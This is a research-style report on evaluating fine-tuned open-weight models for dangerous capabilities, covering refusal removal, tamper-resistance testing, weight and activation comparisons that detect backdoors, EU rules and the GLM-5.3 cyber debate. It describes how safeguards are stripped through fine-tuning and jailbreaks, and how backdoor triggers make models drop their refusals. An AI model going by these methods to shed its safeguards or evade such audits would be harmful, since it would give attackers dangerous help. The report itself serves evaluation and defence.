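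Comparison with reference answers still missed almost half the planted mistakes, and the experts judged answers to only four tasks. The AI marking model can also report faults that aren't there, which the researchers tried to offset by averaging over several rounds. An assessor who uses automatic marking should have experts mark a sample by hand, and should plant some mistakes to measure how many the automatic marking catches.

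### Toolkits for testing modified models

Two free software packages automate parts of this work. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit tests a model before and after removing its refusals. It estimates what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of dangerous requests the model complies with by its accuracy on WMDP. If a model complies with 5% of requests and gets 70% of the WMDP questions right, the result is 0.035. If, after the removal, it complies with 95% and its accuracy falls to 68%, the result is 0.646. The difference, 0.611, is the "safety gap".

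To measure accuracy when a model might refuse, the toolkit compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the start of its reply, and counts the most probable letter as its answer. This works even if a refusal is more probable than any of the letters, but only for multiple-choice questions. In tests on two families of models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the safety gap grew with model size. Larger models contain more knowledge, so removing their refusals makes more knowledge available.

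The product is a rough estimate because it combines averages from two different sets of questions. It would be too high for a model that complied mainly with the requests it was worst at. A model that complied with everything and guessed at random would score 0.25. The toolkit's standard tests also remove refusals without trying to teach the model about a hazardous field. In the tax example, they would detect the 30 points from lost refusals but not the 10 from specialist training.

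The results of fine-tuning can also depend heavily on settings such as the size of each training step, so a tester who tries one unsuitable combination may conclude that a model is hard to modify. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a toolkit that searches these settings automatically, making 40 attempts for each pairing of a model and an attack method. Across 21 open-weight models and nine methods, every model had at least one version that scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean fuller and more convincing answers to harmful requests. Other researchers had specially trained five of the 21 models to resist such changes.

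According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a safeguard often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but other researchers defeat the best safeguards within several hundred training steps. The inventors may have tried fewer settings, or settings that suited their own method. A claim that a model resisted fine-tuning is therefore hard to assess unless the testers also state how many different attempts they made.

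Hossain and colleagues counted only versions whose score on MMLU-Pro fell by no more than 10% of its original value. Some of the excluded versions complied with nearly everything but had lost much of the ability that would make their help useful. For a model that starts at 45%, the limit is a drop of 4.5 percentage points. That is only about twice the standard error of a single score on the 560 questions they used, so chance probably decided some borderline cases. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, which leaves about 40 questions for each if the sample is even. The test can detect serious damage to a model, but it has far too few questions on each subject to detect a narrow gain.

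Both toolkits mainly measure how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues write that neither fully solves the problems of sensitivity to settings and variety of attacks. An assessor could use either to produce the version that doesn't refuse, but would still have to design the specialist training and the domain evaluation.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Developers rarely report tests of modified models. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten popular families of open-weight models released in 2025 and found such tests only for gpt-oss, although six of the ten mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. The documentation for several widely used image and video generators mentioned no such tests. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them.

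*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting chemistry and biology evaluations, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because they found that published reports often gave too little information for outsiders to judge an evaluation's quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to reports that three developers published before it came out. The paper notes that several developers already share many details with government safety institutes, and argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

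Reports on tests of fine-tuned models need some additional details, some of which could help an attacker. Dividing these details as follows would let readers judge the evidence without giving them the means to repeat the training.

| Part of the evaluation | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Assumed budget, skills, data and tools | – |
| Training | General method, number of versions tried, total cost | Training data, exact settings, trained weights |
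| Questions | Subjects, formats, number, similarity to the training material | Hazardous questions and all their answers |
| Marking | Agreement with experts, share of planted mistakes caught | Reference answers on hazardous tasks |
| Results | General scores, domain scores and refusal rates for every version, with confidence intervals | The model's hazardous answers |
| Conclusion | Danger thresholds and the date the developer set them | – |

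Developers can often publish more detailed results than they do now, with little risk. They could number the questions, leave out the text, and state which questions each version of the model answered correctly and which questions are related. Outsiders could then compare the versions question by question and calculate confidence intervals without seeing anything hazardous. They would still have to trust the developer that the questions were good.

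Researchers differ in how much they publish. Dombrowski and colleagues published more than 1,100 AI-generated dangerous requests but withheld the answers. Wallace and colleagues gave only an outline of their training, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat it. A developer that withholds this much should let independent reviewers with suitable security examine the details. Comparisons of training methods are the hardest case, because readers need to know that the testers tried several, but naming the one that worked best could save an attacker most of the failed attempts. A developer can publish the number of methods and the range of scores, and give the names only to the reviewers.

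## Finding strengthened models after release

A careful evaluation of one model can take weeks, and people publish modified models far faster than that. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) counts 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, on November 26, 2026. Testing each one for an hour on a chip that rents for $4 an hour would cost about $13 million, and an hour is too short to seriously elicit a model's capabilities. An assessor could skip the many repositories that hold image or speech models, but the rest still include very large families of related models. In July 2025, Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one small Meta model and more than 1,000 of one from Alibaba (*Watch the Weights*, 2025). Casper and colleagues write that continuous monitoring would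 have to handle potentially thousands of new models a day.

A regulator or hosting site therefore needs cheap ways to decide which models deserve a proper test.

### What labels and file scans can find

Simple automatic checks already work at this scale. The repository count comes from a security researcher's scan of every public model on the site for malicious software. The scan found five repositories with harmful files, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. But a malware scan checks for dangerous programs hidden in a file and doesn't measure what the model can do, so a model with a new hazardous skill would pass.

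Labels are another source of information that is easy to check. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July more than 6,500 models on the site carried tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, equal to about 0.2% of the November total. The site's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down one model that its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks, but left up others with similar marketing. The company did not answer questions about the difference.

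The policy depends on what a model is designed for, and the removal of a model's refusals doesn't show what it is designed for. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool just turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the results to everyone.

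The tags also don't show whether a model has gained any skill. Stokel-Walker cites tests in which Anthropic measured a recent open-weight model's skill and refusals separately. The model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In the refusal tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone. A model that someone had made much better at chemistry might carry no tag.

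### Tracing a model's ancestry

An assessor who knows which released model a derivative came from knows roughly what that model could do before anyone modified it. Uploaders often name the original, and an assessor can check the claim by comparing the two models' weights. Developers normally start training from random weights, so the weights of two separately trained models match no better than chance. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay recognisably close to the original's.

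An ancestry test assesses whether two models share an origin by measuring how closely their weights match and comparing the result with what one would expect from unrelated models. Casper and colleagues describe several such tests and a method that reconstructs a whole family tree of models from weights alone.

Comparing two models takes little computation, but 3.27 million models form about 5.4 trillion pairs. Comparing each upload only with well-known models of the same design would avoid nearly all of these. Even so, Casper and colleagues expect that charting the models on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons.

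Current ancestry tests also have trouble with models made by averaging the weights of several others, because they mostly assume a single parent. A model trained on another model's answers can acquire some of that model's skills without inheriting any of its weights. Casper and colleagues give no error rates for ancestry tests, but say that anyone using them would have to allow for both false matches and missed matches.

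Developers could make tracing easier by planting a watermark, an identifying pattern, in the weights before release, but current watermarks can disappear after ordinary modifications such as fine-tuning. Developers could also supply a cryptographic proof of how they trained a model, showing, for example, that they left out certain data, but producing such a proof for a large model takes far too much computation.

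An assessor who knows which original model each derivative came from can test the original once and use its scores as the baseline for thousands of derivatives. Knowing the original doesn't reveal what a derivative learned in fine-tuning.

### Comparing the weights

With both sets of weights, an assessor can also study the change that training made. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the original weights from the new ones and split the difference into separate patterns, ordered by size:

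ΔW = W_new − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, v describes the internal activity that triggers it, u is the direction in which it then pushes the model's activity, and σ is its strength. The researchers keep the 20 strongest patterns from each of two grids of weights in every layer. Those 20 capture all of the change that rank-16 LoRA makes to a grid, but they may miss some of the change from full fine-tuning, which can be spread over many more patterns.

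The researchers then run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record how strongly its activity lines up with each direction u. The method flags a new conversation as unusual if its value in any direction falls outside the range seen so far. After n conversations, the chance that the latest one set a record high or low in a given direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the rate of false alarms is therefore at most about 2t/n. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models they studied, has 1,120 directions, so this bound falls below 1% after about 224,000 conversations.

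They tested the method on models with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model drop its refusals. In eight of nine setups it caught at least 93% of the answers that followed a trigger, and in the ninth it caught two-thirds. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Results varied more for models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. The method caught 91% of answers about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of answers about hazardous subjects from a model trained to forget those.

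An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can read the conversations that line up most strongly with each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models and had another AI model summarise the most extreme ones. In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with two in Meta's Llama and one in OLMo, a model with public training data. But the number of directions is a poor measure of how much a behaviour has changed. Qwen used emoji most, in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, but OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in only 6%.

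Because OLMo's training data is public, the researchers could also examine samples of it. Political material made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of those samples, yet none of the directions was about politics. The researchers suggest that material in the training data doesn't always change a model's behaviour. That is plausible, since OLMo had also trained on a fair amount of mathematics and was still poor at it. An assessor still has to test a model to find out what it can do.

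The method can only find behaviour that the chosen conversations bring out, so a sample without tax questions is unlikely to reveal training on tax law. The researchers didn't test it on a model with an added hazardous skill. They measured false alarms as a share of conversations, so their rate is a poor guide to how many harmless models an auditor would wrongly suspect.

### Comparing the activity inside two models

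Another approach is to give both models the same text and compare their internal activity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 samples of random web text. They looked at the first five tokens of each sample, in the middle layer of each model, and calculated the average difference at each position:

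δ = average of (h_new − h_original)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at that point. The researchers used two tools to interpret the difference, δ. One converts δ into the words it most resembles. The other adds an amplified δ to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answers unrelated questions, which pushes its answers towards the training material.

One of their models had learned false facts about baking cakes. When it read web text unrelated to cakes, the words that emerged included "culinary". When the researchers amplified the difference, the model answered an equally unrelated request, for a joke about a barista and a physicist, with text resembling a baking manual.

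This probably happens because every training example was about the same subject, so a model can lower its loss a little by favouring that subject regardless of the input text. When the researchers removed this tendency, three models got worse at predicting their training material, and two of those three got better at predicting unrelated text.

The comparison needs only 50,000 tokens from each model, so it takes very little compute once both models are running. In a check on ten models, it still worked when the researchers used the base model instead of the immediate parent, a chat model, so an assessor might not need to know the exact ancestor.

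### Automated auditors

Reading such clues by hand for thousands of models would take too long. Minder and colleagues used an automated auditor built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The auditor received the words and the altered answers, and could send up to five prompts to both models to check its guesses. It then described the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another AI model graded the description from 1 to 5.

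The researchers tried this on 33 models that had learned false facts, bad advice, a word-guessing game or a love of cats.

| What the auditor had | Broad purpose found (grade 2 or higher) | Most details found (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison results and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Comparison results only | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty prompts and no comparison results | 39% | 1% |

Most of the success came from the comparison, since an auditor that had it but asked no questions did much better than one that could only chat with the models. However, the standard for a grade of 2 was low. Naming the main topic was enough for the models with false facts. Knowing the topic would still be useful for sorting models, because an assessor mainly needs to know which domain evaluation to run.

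The 91% is probably too high for models that people share online. Researchers had made all 33 models for experiments, using unusually uniform data. Broad training for chat left little or no trace, and more realistic training in one field left a weaker trace. Minder and colleagues warn that the signals in their models are artificially strong. The largest model had 32 billion weights, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because the percentages cover only models with something to find, they don't measure how often the auditor would invent a purpose for an ordinary model.

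### From a suspicion to a short test

None of these methods measures skill. A model with traces of chemistry training may now plan reactions well, or it may only tend to discuss them. A hosting site or government institute could use the methods to choose models for a short domain evaluation, then run full evaluations only on those that score well above the models they were fine-tuned from.

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 new models are released, and 100 of them have a dangerous gain in a narrow capability. Comparing each model with its original catches 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The short test also catches 80%, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

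| Step | Models examined | With a real gain | Cost per model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original | 100,000 | 100 | $2 | $200,000 |
| Short domain evaluation | 2,078 | 80 | $10 | $20,780 |
| Full evaluation | 164 | 64 | $5,000 | $820,000 |

The whole process costs about $1 million, while full evaluations of all 100,000 models would cost $500 million. The process misses 36 of the 100 strengthened models. The comparison wrongly flags just 2% of harmless models, but harmless models are so much more common that only about 4% of the models it flags have a real gain. It therefore makes more sense to test flagged models than to remove them because of the flag alone.

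The short test should compare each derivative's answers, question by question, with those of a version of its original model that doesn't refuse. The assessor needs to make that version only once per model family. Assessors should test derivatives of the strongest originals first, since those could do the most with a new skill.

The site should also test a random sample of the models that the comparison didn't flag, because nobody yet knows how many hazardous gains the comparison would miss. If 3,000 of these models showed no gain on a reliable test, the share of all unflagged models with a hazardous gain would probably be below 0.1%. In this example, that could still be nearly 100 models, so random testing can reveal whether the comparison misses a large share of them but can't rule out rare cases.

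### What EU law asks of people who modify models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. If a developer uploads a model to a hosting site, the European Commission treats the developer, not the site, as the provider (*Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

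Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The guidelines' indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that amount and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one without.

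The resulting duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document the changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. Free and open-source releases are exempt from some of the documentation. If the original model has systemic risk, though, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the open-source exemption does not apply. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

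The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also order a provider to recall a model, although downloaded copies would remain.

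### One-third compared with 0.06%

The fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models falls far below the threshold. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. Using a third of the original computation would require about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as many as the attack used. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that would cost about $25,000 instead of $42.

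This comparison only illustrates the scale, because the rules might not cover the original model. Training it took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than the 10²³ that the guidelines use as a sign of a general-purpose model. The gap in cost is greater for the models that worry regulators most. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third of that computation would cost about $11 million at the same prices, which is more than the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for a well-resourced attacker. Someone could therefore spend millions of dollars strengthening such a model in one hazardous field without becoming its provider under this criterion.

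A compute threshold still has advantages. Modifiers can estimate their computation before they start and know whether the duties will apply without running any tests, so the accountant with her tax model and the hospital with its radiology reports don't have to hire a lawyer. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, because the same training data takes more computation in a larger model. And modifications that use a lot of computation have usually used a lot of data, which matters for duties about copyright and training data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, calls it "primarily forward-looking" and says that its approach may change.

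However, the threshold is nearly useless as a warning of dangerous narrow gains, because the danger depends on what someone trained the model to do and the threshold measures only the amount of training. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, or teach it a subject that was filtered out of its training data, with a tiny fraction of the original computation. Lowering the threshold to 0.05% would catch the fine-tuning by O'Brien and colleagues, but it would also catch many harmless projects and still miss most removals of refusals.

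Regulators could instead measure the change in a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined this option for the European Commission's research service in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They describe two approaches. One is to compare the original and modified models' ability profiles or individual answers, and the other is to use proxies such as computation and data. The study is part of a series that the Commission says informed its guidelines.

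Measuring a model's behaviour is closer to what matters, but a broad profile of its abilities could miss a narrow gain in dangerous capability, just as a general benchmark can. Counting changed answers would flag many harmless models, since even compressing a model changes a good number of its answers. The tests would have to cover hazardous fields specifically. Small companies would struggle to run such tests themselves, and it would be unwise to give the questions to everyone who modifies a model.

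It would probably be better to keep the compute threshold for documentation and use domain evaluations to decide who has safety duties. An official evaluator could run the short test on models that the comparison methods flag, so most modifiers would never have to do anything. The guidelines leave some room for this, because their basic criterion is a significant change in capabilities and the one-third figure is only indicative. The FAQ is stricter. Under its wording, modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third, so the Commission would need to clarify that a smaller modification can also count.

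Even then, someone who wanted to cause harm would be unlikely to register as a provider. The rule would mainly reach people who intend to obey the law, such as the biology company in METR's example that retrains a model for its own work and publishes the result. For everyone else, only the original developer can act before the weights are public. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk. This implies that a provider should foresee the effects of much smaller ones, which is a good legal argument for requiring an adversarial fine-tuning test before release.

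## How much danger the extra training adds

A rise from 50% to 60% on a domain evaluation doesn't show how much more harm someone could do. Another model may already offer the same ability, and the person using it may still lack money, materials or practical skill. Much of the argument in 2026 has concerned GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and the weights for GLM-5.3 followed in August.

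### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Absolute risk is the total danger once the model is out, whatever its source. OpenAI relied mainly on marginal risk when it judged gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that the company relied on it more than in earlier releases because developers can do so little after publishing a model's weights. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about as well as existing open models. An attacker who couldn't get gpt-oss would have used one of those, so withholding it would have prevented little harm.

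The argument depends on what counts as already available. Comparing one open-weight model with another is fairest, since neither can be recalled once released. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, since attackers can jailbreak closed models too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks for closed models from xAI and Google, each of which worked on many kinds of request. But a company can patch a closed model, and it can't patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. An open model can therefore add risk even if it is no more capable than a closed one.

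Absolute risk matters too because, as Wallace and colleagues warn, a series of small steps can add up. Suppose a score of 60 means a model gives a novice dangerous help, and the best open model scores 40. If each new release beats the previous best by 3 points, the seventh scores 61. All seven developers could truthfully say that their release added little, because the baseline rose each time. Also comparing each release with a fixed danger threshold would reveal the cumulative increase.

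### Waiting for the next release

Some people think general progress matters much more than narrow fine-tuning, because an attacker who wants a more capable model can wait a few months and download one instead of training it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports this view. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber skills similar to those of a closed Anthropic model from February. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. CAISI later gave Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of July, a score of 32%. Anyone who had waited about six weeks would have gained more than ten points by downloading the newer model. The extra methods OpenAI tried on gpt-oss never added more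 than four points on its cyber tests, although those tests were different.

CAISI's results also suggest which general abilities matter.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science exam) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

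The four models rank in the same order on PortBench and ExploitBench, but their scores on the science exam are nearly the same. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with exploit-building improving along with ordinary programming. If so, a developer that trains its model to program better may also make it better at attacks without intending to.

An attacker may not need to remove refusals. GLM-5.2 never refused SaferAI's cyber and biology tasks, and SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused any of the ten long exploit-building tasks that didn't state one. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested.

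### GLM-5.3 and what further training did

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, which complicates the argument about waiting. The company announced that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning training after pretraining (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) lists the scores. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference well within what chance could produce. On a second test, of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 gained full control of a program's execution in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6% and GLM-5.2 in none.

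Four successes are weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is more capable than GLM-5.2, although Anthropic treats the rise from zero as crossing a threshold. If the two models were equally good, each tried every task once, and their results differed on four tasks, all four differences would favour the same model about one time in eight. Tests by the security research firm Irregular are further evidence of a real improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 finished none of a set of long attack scenarios, though it often completed the early stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. Irregular had not recorded a stronger performance from an openly available model.

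GLM-5.2's weights were therefore already a base for much stronger attacks, even though the released version had completed few or none in tests. However, Z.ai had a developer's resources, and it trained GLM-5.3 on general coding and long tasks as well as cyber tasks. Z.ai called the cyber skills "emergent" in its announcement, which suggests that they came from the broader training, but it had also trained for them directly. To separate the effects of the broader and cyber training, Z.ai would have to train a version without the cyber tasks and test both. Until then, GLM-5.3 is good evidence that further training can add a great deal of capability, but weak evidence that a small team could do the same with a narrow dataset.

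Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so readers have reason to check its findings, and they can because the weights are public. Fasano and colleagues cite a separate CAISI assessment that also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### Who gains the ability

The opposing view is that the number of people who can use a dangerous model matters more than how capable the best available model is. A criminal group may gain nothing from an ability that only the best-funded laboratories have, but may gain a lot from a slightly weaker model that it can run privately.

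Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that open-weight models could help criminals at many points in their work. Criminals could use them to look for unknown software flaws without a provider noticing. With fine-tuning, the models could also keep up long fraudulent relationships with victims in convincing local language, with little human supervision. This kind of fraud needs only a fairly good model that behaves consistently in one role. Narrow fine-tuning tends to produce such a model, and a test of exploit-writing would not detect the improvement.

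Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. Anyone who downloads an already modified version avoids that cost. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques that leave the weights unchanged got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. AISI's estimates suggest that running a model is also inexpensive, at roughly $46 for a long simulated network attack with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled.

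The two views conflict less than they seem to. General progress determines roughly what an open model could do with more training. Cheap fine-tuning affects how soon the model can do a particular job, and for how many people. A tax firm may fine-tune today's model even if a later general model would be good enough, because it has returns to file this year.

Events since GLM-5.3's release don't settle the dispute. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the model's weights had been public for over a month with little public evidence of change, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it, and gives more credit to people who predicted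 a period of instability. A month was too short to judge by. Counts of newly disclosed flaws are also hard to interpret, because defenders find many of them and the counts don't show how often the finder used an open model, let alone a fine-tuned one.

### From a test score to a finished task

Most harmful projects have several stages, and a model may help with only some of them. As a harmless example, suppose a beginner building a wooden boat has to get through five stages, from choosing a design to launching it, and has a 50% chance of success at each. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A model with narrow training might raise the chance of success at one stage to 90%, which would raise the chance of finishing to 5.6%. A generally better model that raised the chance at every stage to only 60% would raise the chance of finishing to 7.8%.

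The chance of finishing also can't be higher than the chance of completing the hardest stage. If the beginner has a 5% chance of joining the planks properly by hand, perfect advice on everything else can't raise the chance of finishing above 5%. The value of a narrow gain therefore depends on whether it helps with that stage. In practice the limit is less strict, because people can retry, hire help or avoid a difficult step.

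The first obstacles to fine-tuning are likely to be data and expertise. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. A novice would therefore depend on someone more skilled to make and share the model, and would have trouble recognising its mistakes. They measured a model's contribution to risk only by its test scores, but acknowledge that its tendency to make things up and how easy it is to run could matter too.

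Physical work is less of an obstacle to cyberattacks, which usually need no laboratory. One Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. According to Vonk, it found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Epoch AI obtained a similar result with Firefox. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to set up such a page and get people to visit it. Professionals ran both tests, so the tests measure how much time the model saved an expert, not whether a beginner could have done it.

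### Studies with human novices

A controlled human study directly measures how much AI models help novices complete a task. Researchers randomly assign novices to use either AI models or only ordinary internet access, then compare how many in each group succeed. The difference is called human uplift.

The research organisation Active Site ran such a trial with 153 participants in a real biology laboratory in the summer of 2025, and published it as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. The AI group did better on four of five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Because few people finished and each group had only about 76 people, the trial could reliably have detected only a rise from 7% to about 22%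 or more.

Results were very different for biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

The two studies suggest that written biology tests exaggerate what a novice can do at a laboratory bench, though the tests may be a fair guide to how much a model helps with planning and analysis. Both studies used models from 2025, which are now well behind the best, so a null result offers little reassurance about current models. Neither study isolated the effect of fine-tuning. To do that, researchers would need to give two groups the same harmless laboratory task, one with an original model that doesn't refuse and the other with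 a fine-tuned version. If the fine-tuned model scored ten points higher on a written test but the two groups did equally well at the bench, the narrow gain would matter much less than the score implied.

### What open weights do for defence and testing

Defenders use the same skills as attackers. The security company Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The opinion letter *when guardrails go wrong* cites the attack as an example of how open models make defence easier, and argues that openness makes technology safer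 by exposing it to scrutiny.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks the defensive case is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. His argument is about speed, so it leaves room for defenders who get a head start. Anthropic tried to provide one by offering Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. This approach gives some of the benefit of openness without giving the model to attackers, but only the organisations Anthropic chooses receive that benefit. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

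A head start also doesn't last long if open models are only months behind. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that governments can no longer confine these abilities to well-meaning users. On this view, spending money on fixing software does more good than trying further to restrict access. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. This is less reassuring for biology, because protecting everyone against a new disease is harder than sending out a software update.

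Openness improves safety testing more directly. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, then checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Its capability tests of the closed models used versions that the public can't get, with some safeguards switched off. Outsiders can also fine-tune an open model and examine its internals. Much of the research on forgetting, filtering and comparing weights required that access.

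But most of this testing happens too late to affect the release. CAISI's report is dated three weeks after GLM-5.2 came out, and Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 appeared about a month after that model could be downloaded. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place and tested no modified version. Public weights let independent testers try adversarial fine-tuning, but don't ensure that anyone does. Giving approved testers the weights a few months before release would keep much of the benefit while the developer could still change its mind about releasing them.

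### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could measure, such as whether a small team gains more by fine-tuning a current model or by waiting for the next, and whether the fine-tuned model helps novices finish a task. Researchers could also track whether defenders repair flaws faster than attackers use them. Lambert says that the strongest warnings about open models amount to a prediction that events can prove wrong. People who worry about misuse have made testable predictions too. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) gives nine about such an attack, and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it.

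Commercial interests make the factual disputes harder to follow. Lawfare cites an Axios source who said that every three to five months, leading American AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration to ban open-weight models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, sells the chips that run them. These motives are a good reason to prefer results that a competitor or government institute can repeat, though they don't make anyone's measurements wrong.

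Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Suppose all sides agreed that releasing a certain model would help thousands of small security teams and carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster. Some people would accept that risk and others wouldn't, and no benchmark could settle who was right. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Someone who worries greatly about concentrated power may reasonably accept more risk of misuse.

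People also disagree about who should have to prove their case. A developer can't take back weights once it has released them, which favours waiting when the evidence is poor and the possible harm is very large. But waiting has drawbacks too, especially for defenders who have no other access to a strong model. It seems reasonable to expect the developer of a model near a danger threshold to pay for a serious adversarial fine-tuning test before release, but requiring this for models well below the threshold would mostly delay useful work.
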